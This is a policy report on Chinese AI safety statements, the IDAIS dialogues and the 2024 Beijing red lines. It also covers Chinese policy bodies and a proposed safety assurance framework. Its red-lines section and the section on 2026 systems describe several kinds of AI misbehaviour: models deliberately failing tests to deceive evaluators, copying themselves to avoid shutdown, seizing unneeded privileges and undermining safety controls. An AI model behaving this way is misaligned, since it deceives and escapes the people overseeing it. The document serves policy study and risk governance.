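# Chinese AI scientists' safety statements, company commitments and dialogues with Western researchers

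## Who speaks on AI safety in China, and who decides

Since 2023, some of China's best-known computer scientists have publicly warned, alongside Western colleagues, that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes two early examples. In May 2023, Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October, several prominent Chinese scientists signed an open letter with Western researchers in Oxford, at the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In December 2024, a group of Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a domestic pledge on AI safety.

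Outsiders have a practical reason to ask how well the safety statements of Chinese scientists and companies predict what China would do if Western developers slowed down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from people who worry about AI: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. People usually have little evidence for the prediction that China won't slow down. The question became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, called for slower work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and several of his rivals agreed.

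### Official and unofficial talks

IDAIS is a Track II dialogue. The US diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations, and people now use it for meetings where scientists, scholars and former officials discuss matters of state. Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts.

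Governments tolerate such meetings, and sometimes encourage them, because officials can't easily think aloud when the other side may take anything they say as a position. Staff of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) explain that experts outside government can give their own views and test ideas, and that an unofficial channel can stay open when the official one breaks down. NCAFP's *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy* repeats a definition by William Perry, a former US defence secretary, that Track II fills the gap in the official dialogue.

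The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), the Americans sent technical specialists to discuss safety, the Chinese sent a delegation with more of a foreign-affairs background and other priorities, and the talks stalled. The two governments agreed to start a new dialogue only after Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026. Singer and Sheehan judge that China's early movement on extreme risks was largely confined to its scientists.

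Track II's weakness is that no participant can commit a government. A practitioner writing in Canadian Government Executive objects even to calling it diplomacy, because participants do not represent the state and should not try to. Organisers expect them to have some influence on thinking at home. The value of a Chinese signature on an IDAIS statement therefore depends almost wholly on the signatory's position in the Chinese system.

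### Who holds power over Chinese AI

*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is the best recent account of how China makes AI policy. Sheehan warns that parts of it are informed speculation, because outsiders can barely see the bureaucratic turf wars. But he is firm that real political power lies with the Communist Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies. Xi, the Politburo and the Party's specialist commissions set the direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, has issued the large development plans, including the 2017 national AI plan and the "AI+" programme to spread AI through the economy. Bodies below the State Council issue almost all the binding rules.

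| Body | Part in AI policy | Line to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; runs registration and pre-release testing of models | Serves as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, whose chair is Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy between ministries, though no public document gives it that job; leads AI+ | Close ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who once ran it |
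| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises leaders on scientific strategy; funds national projects | Serves as the office of the Party's science and technology commission, whose chair is Ding Xuexiang of the Politburo Standing Committee |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Handles industrial uses and standards; supplies technical support for the CAC's rules | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member, oversees it |
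| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy; its arms control department coordinates AI policy within the ministry | Works with the Party's foreign affairs commission |

Sheehan repeatedly finds that the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while more powerful people often lack the experience or inclination. The CAC, which would have to run any mandatory test of frontier models, focuses on domestic matters and has little practice discussing technical issues with foreign officials.

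The most important state think tank for AI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which sits under MIIT, tests models and helps write standards. It also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), through which the companies issued their 2024 pledge. Four state bodies (the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC) led the alliance's founding in 2017. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, found that 511 of the 567 members named in its March 2020 list were companies, while state-owned firms and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chairs. They think it reasonable to assume that the alliance follows the central government's priorities where those differ from the industry's. Their count is old, but a pledge from such a body is still partly a state document. That makes it weaker evidence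 of what the firms themselves believe and perhaps better evidence of what officials will tolerate.

The scientists who sign international warnings mostly work in universities and research academies. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and chaired an expert committee for MOST. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national AI governance committee. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, now leads a security centre at Tsinghua that holds dialogues with American think tanks. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, though none of the people named here can stop a training run at a private company. In February 2025 this circle got its own platform,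 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

Scholars can sometimes change a rule, though the change may be to loosen it. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that in effect required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate. Scholars held roundtables and published proposals to soften it, Baidu quietly lobbied for the same change, and the July version adopted many of the suggestions. Singer and Sheehan place this in a period when leaders feared that China had fallen behind ChatGPT and wanted growth. The leadership had already begun to favor looser rules, so the episode is limited evidence of the scholars' power to slow anything down.

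State-backed laboratories, mainly the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, form a middle group between the scholars and the industry. Their staff have tested models for political offences and for extreme risks, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that outsiders often can't judge the quality of these tests.

China's frontier models come mainly from private companies. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as firms whose models come close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Their managers decide what to train and when to release it, within limits that the state can tighten quickly. Companies must file a model with the CAC before launching it to the public. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, officials in its home province reportedly began screening its investors, and some of its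 staff reportedly handed in their passports. Companies once had fairly wide latitude on frontier safety, but Singer and Sheehan expect such attention to make them more reluctant to depart from what the Party seems to want.

In China, the people who warn about frontier AI are mostly not the people who build it, and company leaders rarely sound like the scientists. Chan observes that neither China's political leaders nor the founders of its AI companies warn of superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called artificial general intelligence a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. A Jamestown Foundation (2025) analysis treats his remark as a sign that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. An executive's speech is weak evidence of the Party-state's views, but it does show what one large developer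 is aiming for.

### One word for safety and security

In English, "safety" means protection against accidents and general harm, and "security" means protection against an adversary. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out. Translators have to choose between the two, which can hide what an author meant. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, uses "AI safety risks" in its preamble but lists "equal emphasis on development and security" among its principles.

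For Chinese officials, *anquan* (safety or security) includes the security of Party rule. Researchers at the China Media Project, who study Chinese political language, examined standards for generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks, and the first listed are breaches of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The researchers count ten of the seventeen companies that signed the 2024 safety pledge among the contributors to these standards. They infer that the signatories probably understood "AI safety and security" in the pledge largely in this sense. Translators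 at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise read China's generative AI standards as a response to leaders' worry about content that the Party finds objectionable.

Senior officials use the word in the same way. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten political, institutional and ideological security, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). That worry gives him no reason to want frontier AI development to slow down, and may well give him a reason to want China to speed up its own.

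*Anquan* does not always mean censorship. Sheehan writes that the CAC's concerns have widened over the past two years or so to include AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the behaviour of AI agents, and that the second version of TC260's framework, in 2025, gave significant space to loss of human control. According to *Κίνα*, on the Greek news site Enikos, which relays a Guardian article, the third version, in September 2026, added the possibility that a system might learn to improve itself. A reader therefore has to check which hazard a Chinese author is describing. A statement that people must be able to shut a model down means much the same in Chinese and English, but a statement only that AI must be *anquan* may refer to a chatbot giving politically unacceptable answers about Taiwan.

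### What counts as a slowdown, and as a response

A Western slowdown means developers or governments outside China deliberately slow frontier AI work without a matching Chinese commitment. Its forms would look quite different from one another when seen from Beijing.

A single company can pause a training run or hold back a model without anyone's consent, and it can reverse that decision within weeks. Its American rivals would carry on, so Chinese engineers would see US frontier models advance much as before.

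A slowdown by several companies is harder to arrange. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists what is missing. The companies would have to agree whether "paced" development means limiting capabilities, computing power, or the share of computing power that goes to new models. They would then need a way to check on each other, perhaps through independent evaluators working inside each firm. Antitrust law might prevent such an agreement, and if one large company defected, almost as much risk would remain as before.

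Legislators could bind the defectors too, and a government with such a law could offer it to other countries as a model. A slowdown required by law is also the only kind that Chinese planners could expect to last if one company's leaders changed their minds. In mid-September 2026, Leicht thought that Trump had no interest in such a law and that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

Safety proposals may be tied to other policies. Amodei combined his call for a slower pace of AI development with a demand for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that American firms would keep their lead. A Chinese official who opposes that combination does not necessarily oppose a slower pace.

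China's state and companies can respond separately. The state can change its testing rules, its subsidies, the allocation of computing power or its willingness to negotiate. The companies can change what they train, when they release it and whether they publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The two already sounded different after Amodei's essay. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang 2026, written with Matt Sheehan) contrasts the harsh reaction of the foreign ministry and state media with the response of much of the technical and policy community, which was sceptical but did not reject the idea outright. Their actions may not match what was said. Chan reports that Chinese companies think runaway self-improvement is still far off and are, if anything, trying to go faster.

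A developer's conduct can also be misread. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and Singer and Sheehan mention that the shortage may have delayed one of DeepSeek's models. If a Chinese laboratory released fewer models during a Western pause, an observer could easily mistake a lack of chips for restraint.

### How a statement can predict behaviour

A safety statement could help forecast Chinese conduct if it shows what insiders believe, comes from people who influence decision-makers, or binds those who sign it. A statement may be strong on one of these points and weak on the others, so for each statement it matters who spoke, what they gave up by speaking, and what the state or the companies then did.

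The idea of cost comes from the study of international relations. The problem that the author of *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from is that people often can't credibly convey what they privately know, since others suspect them of having reasons to misstate it. A costly signal gets round this because someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to send it. A brief from CSET on signals in AI defines them as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, political, reputational or monetary, on failing to follow through, and divides them into four types:

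- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the outset, for example to build testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later and keep falling due, as with continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs come up front but can be recovered over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

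Most of what Chinese scientists have signed is, at best, hand-tying of a mild sort.

A safety statement is stronger evidence of what the speaker believes when it goes against their interests or the views of those around them. A warning about extinction given in front of Chinese officials at a government-backed conference in Shanghai is stronger evidence than the same warning given in Oxford. Organisers of safety dialogues invite people who already worry about safety, so the signatures can show that some eminent Chinese scientists share this worry, but not how common it is.

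If a scientist has influence with the State Council, her statements may help predict policy even if she risked little by making them. But access to officials is easy to mistake for influence. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority remained innovation and growth. Stronger evidence of influence would be a decision that officials probably would not have made without the experts, especially one that slowed AI development or deployment.

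A safety statement binds its signers only if they control the conduct it covers and someone would notice a breach. The IDAIS scientists sign as individuals and don't commit any laboratory. A company controls its own training, so its pledge could bind it, provided that outsiders can see whether the company keeps it and that the company loses something if it doesn't.

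## The 2024 Beijing statement on red lines

In March 2024, thirteen Chinese scientists, scholars and executives and eleven colleagues from other countries signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a short list of things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The group drew it up in Beijing and presented it to Chinese officials the next day. One of the thirteen ran a company that trains frontier models, so the list is useful for checking whether developers who sign such warnings also accept limits on their own work.

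### How the series began

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first IDAIS meeting from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao are both Turing Award winners. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). According to Tsinghua AIR, more than twenty people took part, not all of whom signed the joint statement. It has nineteen signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

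The organisers and funders were mostly Western. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, ran the event with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, was part of FAR.AI before becoming an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Two American foundations have paid for much of the work. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists two grants totalling $1,167,513, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

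The Oxford signatories had already asked for red lines but had not said where to draw them. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints their text in English and Chinese. They wanted any system that crossed a line to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. They asked governments to register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives, and to require independent audits. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. Some of these proposals were gone by the time the group met in Beijing.

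### Two days in Beijing

The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum hosted it, this time with a Chinese institution, the state-backed laboratory BAAI. The visitors included Bengio, Russell, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, another Turing Award winner. The Chinese participants included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former vice minister Fu Ying, and both the founding and the current chairman of BAAI.

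On the first day, scientists described their research agendas and the group discussed possible regulation. The day ended with the consensus statement. Ord said afterwards that there had been "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024).

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, attended but is not listed as a signatory. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials expressed enthusiasm for the statement, and the discussion centred on the need for international cooperation. The account does not name the officials or their ministries.

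The Financial Times article *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* took the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. That seems right, since BAAI could hardly have hosted foreign scientists to discuss existential risk if the authorities had objected, but the document the officials welcomed required nothing of them. Their approval also made it safer for Chinese scientists to sign, so the signatures are weaker evidence of private conviction and better evidence that the state was content for eminent people to talk in public about losing control of AI.

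### The five lines

The statement opens with a warning that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". The signatories propose red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, call the list non-exhaustive, and promise to build on it at later meetings. It has five entries:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not have the ability to copy itself, or to make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and help. The ban covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability. An agent that rented a server, copied its own weights there and started a second instance, when nobody had asked for one, would cross the line. So would a system that could train a stronger successor on its own.
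- Power seeking: no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent with the job of tidying a company's files might give itself administrator rights that the job didn't need, and keep them.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. A chatbot that could guide people with little training to a workable pathogen would cross this line. A chatbot that explained what any textbook explains probably wouldn't.
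- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". An example would be a model that found a flaw in a hospital's network, broke in and locked the patient records without a person directing the steps.
- Deception: no AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its ability or likelihood to cross the other lines. A model that recognised a hacking test and did badly on purpose, so that the testers passed it as harmless, would be doing this.

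The deception line protects all the others, because they depend on tests that a deceptive model could defeat. The lines are worded inconsistently. Those on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, which a regulator can in principle test before release, while the one on power seeking concerns what a system actually does, so evidence may appear only after the line has been crossed. The statement also doesn't address models that have a forbidden ability but whose developers have added filters to stop people from using it. Read literally, a model that can hack on its own has crossed the cyber line even if it has filters, though its developer would surely disagree.

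Every red line in the statement has "AI system" as its subject, which leaves open who is responsible for a breach. Zeng Yi, one of the signatories, addresses this in a paper on red lines and existential risk, where he, Guan and colleagues want to constrain the people and organisations behind advanced AI as well as the systems.

### The measures proposed

The statement also proposes a way to enforce the red lines. Governments would immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they could see the most advanced AI within their borders and hold back dangerous models. National regulators would adopt requirements aligned across countries, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit finding that each country's rules met the common standard. The signatories also want multilateral institutions with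 enforcement mechanisms to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that equal or surpass humans.

The signatories want ways of testing for each red line to be ready before there is a meaningful risk that a system will cross it. Developers would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. In 2024 nobody knew how to prove this about a large language model, so in practice developers would have to rely on tests. The signatories also call for more exchanges between safety researchers, and they repeat the Oxford demand that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

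The statement's Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI. The title does not mention red lines, and its word for safety, *anquan*, can also mean security. A year later, in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Gu (2025) described the statement as an appeal to the industry to rein in AI and prevent its abuse. Gu's summary mentions neither self-copying nor deception.

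### What the text leaves out

The signatories left every threshold to be set later. They didn't say how much help with a weapon is substantial, how large a financial loss is serious, or what makes an increase in power undue. Registration would begin above "certain" levels, which they didn't specify.

The Beijing statement does not assign anyone to decide whether a particular model has crossed a red line. An international audit would assess only countries' regulations, and the only stated penalty, loss of market access, would fall on countries with weak rules. The statement defines the red lines, which the Oxford statement had not done, but it drops Oxford's rule of immediate shutdown.

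The Beijing text also doesn't mention open source, although Oxford's registration scheme had explicitly covered open-source copies. The change may reflect the views of the Chinese participants. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates a Beijing panel from later that March at which three of the signatories spoke. Xue Lan said that governments and firms should encourage open source. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, treated it as a business strategy by which the third- or fourth-placed company may open its models to gain some advantage over the leaders. Zhang Hongjiang thought open models were easier to check, but he wanted every model to pass a safety certification before release.

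No signatory commits to slowing or stopping anything, which is the statement's largest gap for anyone trying to predict China's response to a Western slowdown. The signatories ask governments to prevent systems that breach the red lines, everywhere and under a common standard. The statement does not cover what Chinese developers should do if American ones held back on their own. A Chinese official could even cite it against acting alone, because it relies entirely on coordination.

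Zhang Hongjiang and Zhang Ya-Qin had both twice signed the demand that a third of AI research spending go to safety, but they suggested lower figures when speaking in China. At the March panel, Zhang Hongjiang said he had been surprised to hear that 95% of research spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety, and he asked whether AI should then spend 10 or 15%, since it too might lead to human extinction. Zhang Ya-Qin asked for 10% at a forum in Shanghai that July, according to AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI holds the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum*. AI Safety in China found it promising that they argued for any minimum, because the position is controversial. The lower figures probably better reflect what they thought Chinese companies and ministries might accept.

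Official behaviour showed little sign of change in the weeks around the meeting. On 15 March the National Natural Science Foundation of China published its guide to grants for new AI methods, which covered 25 projects at 800,000 yuan each and six at 3 million. Its safety section was mostly about problems such as data poisoning and backdoor attacks, with little on aligning advanced systems. The foundation presumably drafted the guide before the scientists met, so it shows the foundation's priorities before the meeting. On 24 March Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told the China Development Forum that AI might surpass people in some domains and threaten humanity's common interests. AI Safety in China found no new official position in his speech.

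### The Chinese signatories

The list of signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* includes nobody who was then a serving Chinese minister or regulator. The thirteen Chinese names are these:

| Signatory | Post | Access to decision-makers, or control of a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | High personal standing with the leadership; runs academic institutes |
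| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua; heads its Institute for AI International Governance | Counsellor to the State Council; sits on the national AI governance expert committee |
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Knows the foreign-policy system from inside |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of national and UN advisory bodies; runs academic research centres |
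| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of AIR, Tsinghua | Runs an academic institute; once ran Baidu |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman of BAAI | Influence mainly among scientists and in industry |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI; professor at Peking University | Led a state-backed laboratory |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director of BAAI | Led a state-backed laboratory |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University | Runs a university group on AI alignment |
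| Zhang Peng | Founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI | Ran a developer of frontier models |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Led research, though not the company |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive of RealAI | Ran an AI company |
| Tian Suning | Chairman of China Broadband Capital and of AsiaInfo | Investor and executive; no AI laboratory |

Of the thirteen, Xue has the most direct access to government, and he used it, or at least spoke where officials would notice. In an interview with China Newsweek, a state-run magazine, on 19 March, he called for international "bottom lines" on AI risk, modelled on civil aviation safety, and for preventing AGI from escaping human control. AI Safety in China called his remarks that month, and Zhang Hongjiang's, probably the strongest either had made in public. Xue's signature seems to have been part of a real effort to address AI risk.

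Zhang Peng is the most important signatory among the laboratory heads, because Zhipu AI competes at the frontier. AI Safety in China noted that neither he nor Li Hang had voiced major concern about frontier risks before, which makes their signatures more informative than those of Yao or Zeng, whose worries were already public. It also noted that the statement has no binding requirements, so neither man's company had committed to any concrete safety measure. Three employees of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later worked with Concordia AI on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), though it is unclear whether Zhang's signature helped bring that about. Nobody then working for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek or Moonshot signed the Beijing statement.

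### The Cold War comparison

The signatories write that cooperation among scientists and governments helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and that humanity needs to coordinate this way again. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, the unofficial meetings of scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Part of the Cold War comparison holds up. Rivals shared an interest in survival then, as they do now, and scientists could meet when officials found it awkward. AI should be easier in one respect, because a system that escaped human control would threaten its makers as well, whereas Soviet missiles were designed to threaten Americans. Xue made this point when he spoke of "obvious common interests" in preventing loss of control.

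The nuclear comparison is too hopeful in other respects. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and could order cuts themselves, but private companies own most frontier models. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show what a model is able to do, and a model that crossed the deception line would be able to mislead closer inspectors too. AI models also earn money, which nuclear warheads did not, so restraint costs their owners more and rivals gain more by carrying on.

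Nuclear testing is the closest precedent for a voluntary pause. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The 1963 treaty set a limit that lasted, banning the kinds of test that the other side could detect from a distance while still allowing underground tests. This history supports the signatories' programme of common rules and checks much more than it supports the idea that China would follow an American pause that included neither.

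### The lines against the systems of 2026

Within nine months of the meeting, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed one of the red lines. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested systems built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which were weaker than the leading models of the time. They reported that both could copy themselves, and could use this ability to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of replicas. Earlier evaluators had not found this ability. A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), attributes the difference to earlier evaluators having tested subtasks one at a time, while the new experiments ran the task from end to end.

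The Fudan group can reasonably argue that the two models crossed the Beijing statement's red line, because its wording forbids the ability to self-copy. But anyone can download these models, so copying them is not hard. A laboratory exercise also omits much of what would make a real escape difficult, such as stealing well-guarded weights, paying for computers and staying unnoticed.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed recent frontier models for seven kinds of risk that cover most of the Beijing list, including self-replication, autonomous AI research, cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and deception. It defined red lines as intolerable thresholds that call for suspending development or deployment, and yellow lines as early warnings. It placed every model in the green or yellow zone, so none had crossed a red line. Seven months earlier,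 another Chinese group had concluded that two middling models had passed the replication line. The most likely explanation is that the two groups drew the line in different places, because the Beijing signatories had never specified where it lay.

Those ratings date from July 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so a green or yellow rating from then doesn't show that a system from late 2026 is safe.

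Half of the Beijing signatories, including Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, later came close to saying that AI systems had crossed the red line on deception. In July 2025 they signed the statement of the fourth IDAIS meeting, in Shanghai, which said that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. It did not say that any system could consistently mislead its designers, which is what the Beijing line forbids. The Shanghai statement also called on the world to establish verifiable red lines, as though none existed yet.

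The cyber line now looks the most likely to be crossed. All four founders met again in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reports a warning from the participants that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited technical skill might be able to use some of states' cyberattack methods within a year. This forecast is about people using AI, while the Beijing line concerns AI acting alone. But if the attackers have little skill, most of the skill must come from the AI system.

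The red line on self-improvement permits any amount of AI work on new AI so long as people approve and assist. The signatories did not say how little assistance is too little, so the line could go formally uncrossed almost indefinitely. Whether a system crosses the weapons line depends on the meaning of "substantially" and on what the user could have found without the model. The power-seeking line may be the hardest to apply, because a tester would need to know what the system's task required before calling any gain in power undue.

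No Beijing signatory or government appears to have declared any of the five lines crossed. The Fudan paper comes closest, but Pan was not in the Beijing group, though he signed in Shanghai. Even if someone with authority had accepted his finding, the shutdown of all copies that the Oxford signatories wanted would have been impossible, because people had already downloaded both models. The group did try to give national authorities that power. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice six months after Beijing, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate to their own national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines.

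## The dialogues in Venice, Shanghai and London

The scientists had not settled who would enforce the Beijing red lines, and they spent most of the third IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024, on that problem. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. By the fifth, in London in April 2026, the participants were mainly worried about criminals and terrorists using AI. They never asked anyone to slow AI development as such, although some of their proposals would delay particular models.

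### Venice and the problem of enforcement

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, hosted the Venice meeting with the Safe AI Forum. IDAIS's own *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* dates it to 5–8 September, while IT-Online gives 6–8 September, which fits better with a three-day event. According to Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the participants spent the first day on warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. On the second day they presented their statement to a group of policymakers, not named in the account. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also attended.

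Eleven of the thirty-one signatories worked at Chinese institutions. Seven had already signed in Beijing: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan and Yang Yaodong. The four new signatories were He Tianxing of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped convene the meeting, is also on FAR.AI's list, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, but is not among the signatories on the organisers' page. A senior official of Singapore's technology regulator signed, but no serving Chinese minister or regulator did.

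The signatories called AI safety a "global public good". Economists use "public good" for something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, such as clean air, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. IDAIS concluded from this that states should cooperate on AI safety and keep it separate from their rivalry over capabilities.

If AI safety is a global public good, a slowdown by American developers would lower the risk for China even if China didn't hold back itself, which gives it a reason to free-ride. But protection against loss of control may depend on the least careful developer, and then a free rider would gain little. The signatories seem to have had this second possibility in mind, though they didn't work it out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI,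 took up the idea six months later. Chinese leaders use similar words to mean something else. Premier Li Qiang said in 2025 that AI should be an international public good, and he tied this to helping poorer countries build up their own AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

The first of the three Venice proposals was for emergency preparedness agreements. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents at home, and these authorities would write a global contingency plan together. An international body would bring them together and make sure that every country adopted at least model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs, chosen in advance, that trigger an agreed response). In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

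### How the safety assurance framework would work

The second proposal was a way to turn the red lines into something that a regulator could apply. Put in order, its steps are these:

1. Scientists agree on the red lines and then set early-warning thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a line.
2. States require developers to test their models regularly for dangerous abilities. A model that stays below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
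3. The developer of a model above a threshold writes a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. For the most advanced systems it also covers how the company runs itself, including staff incentives and who answers for mistakes.
4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims before release, with access to its staff, systems and records.
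5. The state can require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.
6. After release, the developer and the authorities keep watching the model. Automatic checks test whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and shut the model down if someone runs it under conditions that the case did not cover.

If a model came close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, its developer might argue that the model can find flaws in software but can't combine them into a working attack. Auditors would repeat the developer's tests. If a customer later connected the model to a tool that supplied the missing step, the argument would no longer hold, and the automatic check should stop the model.

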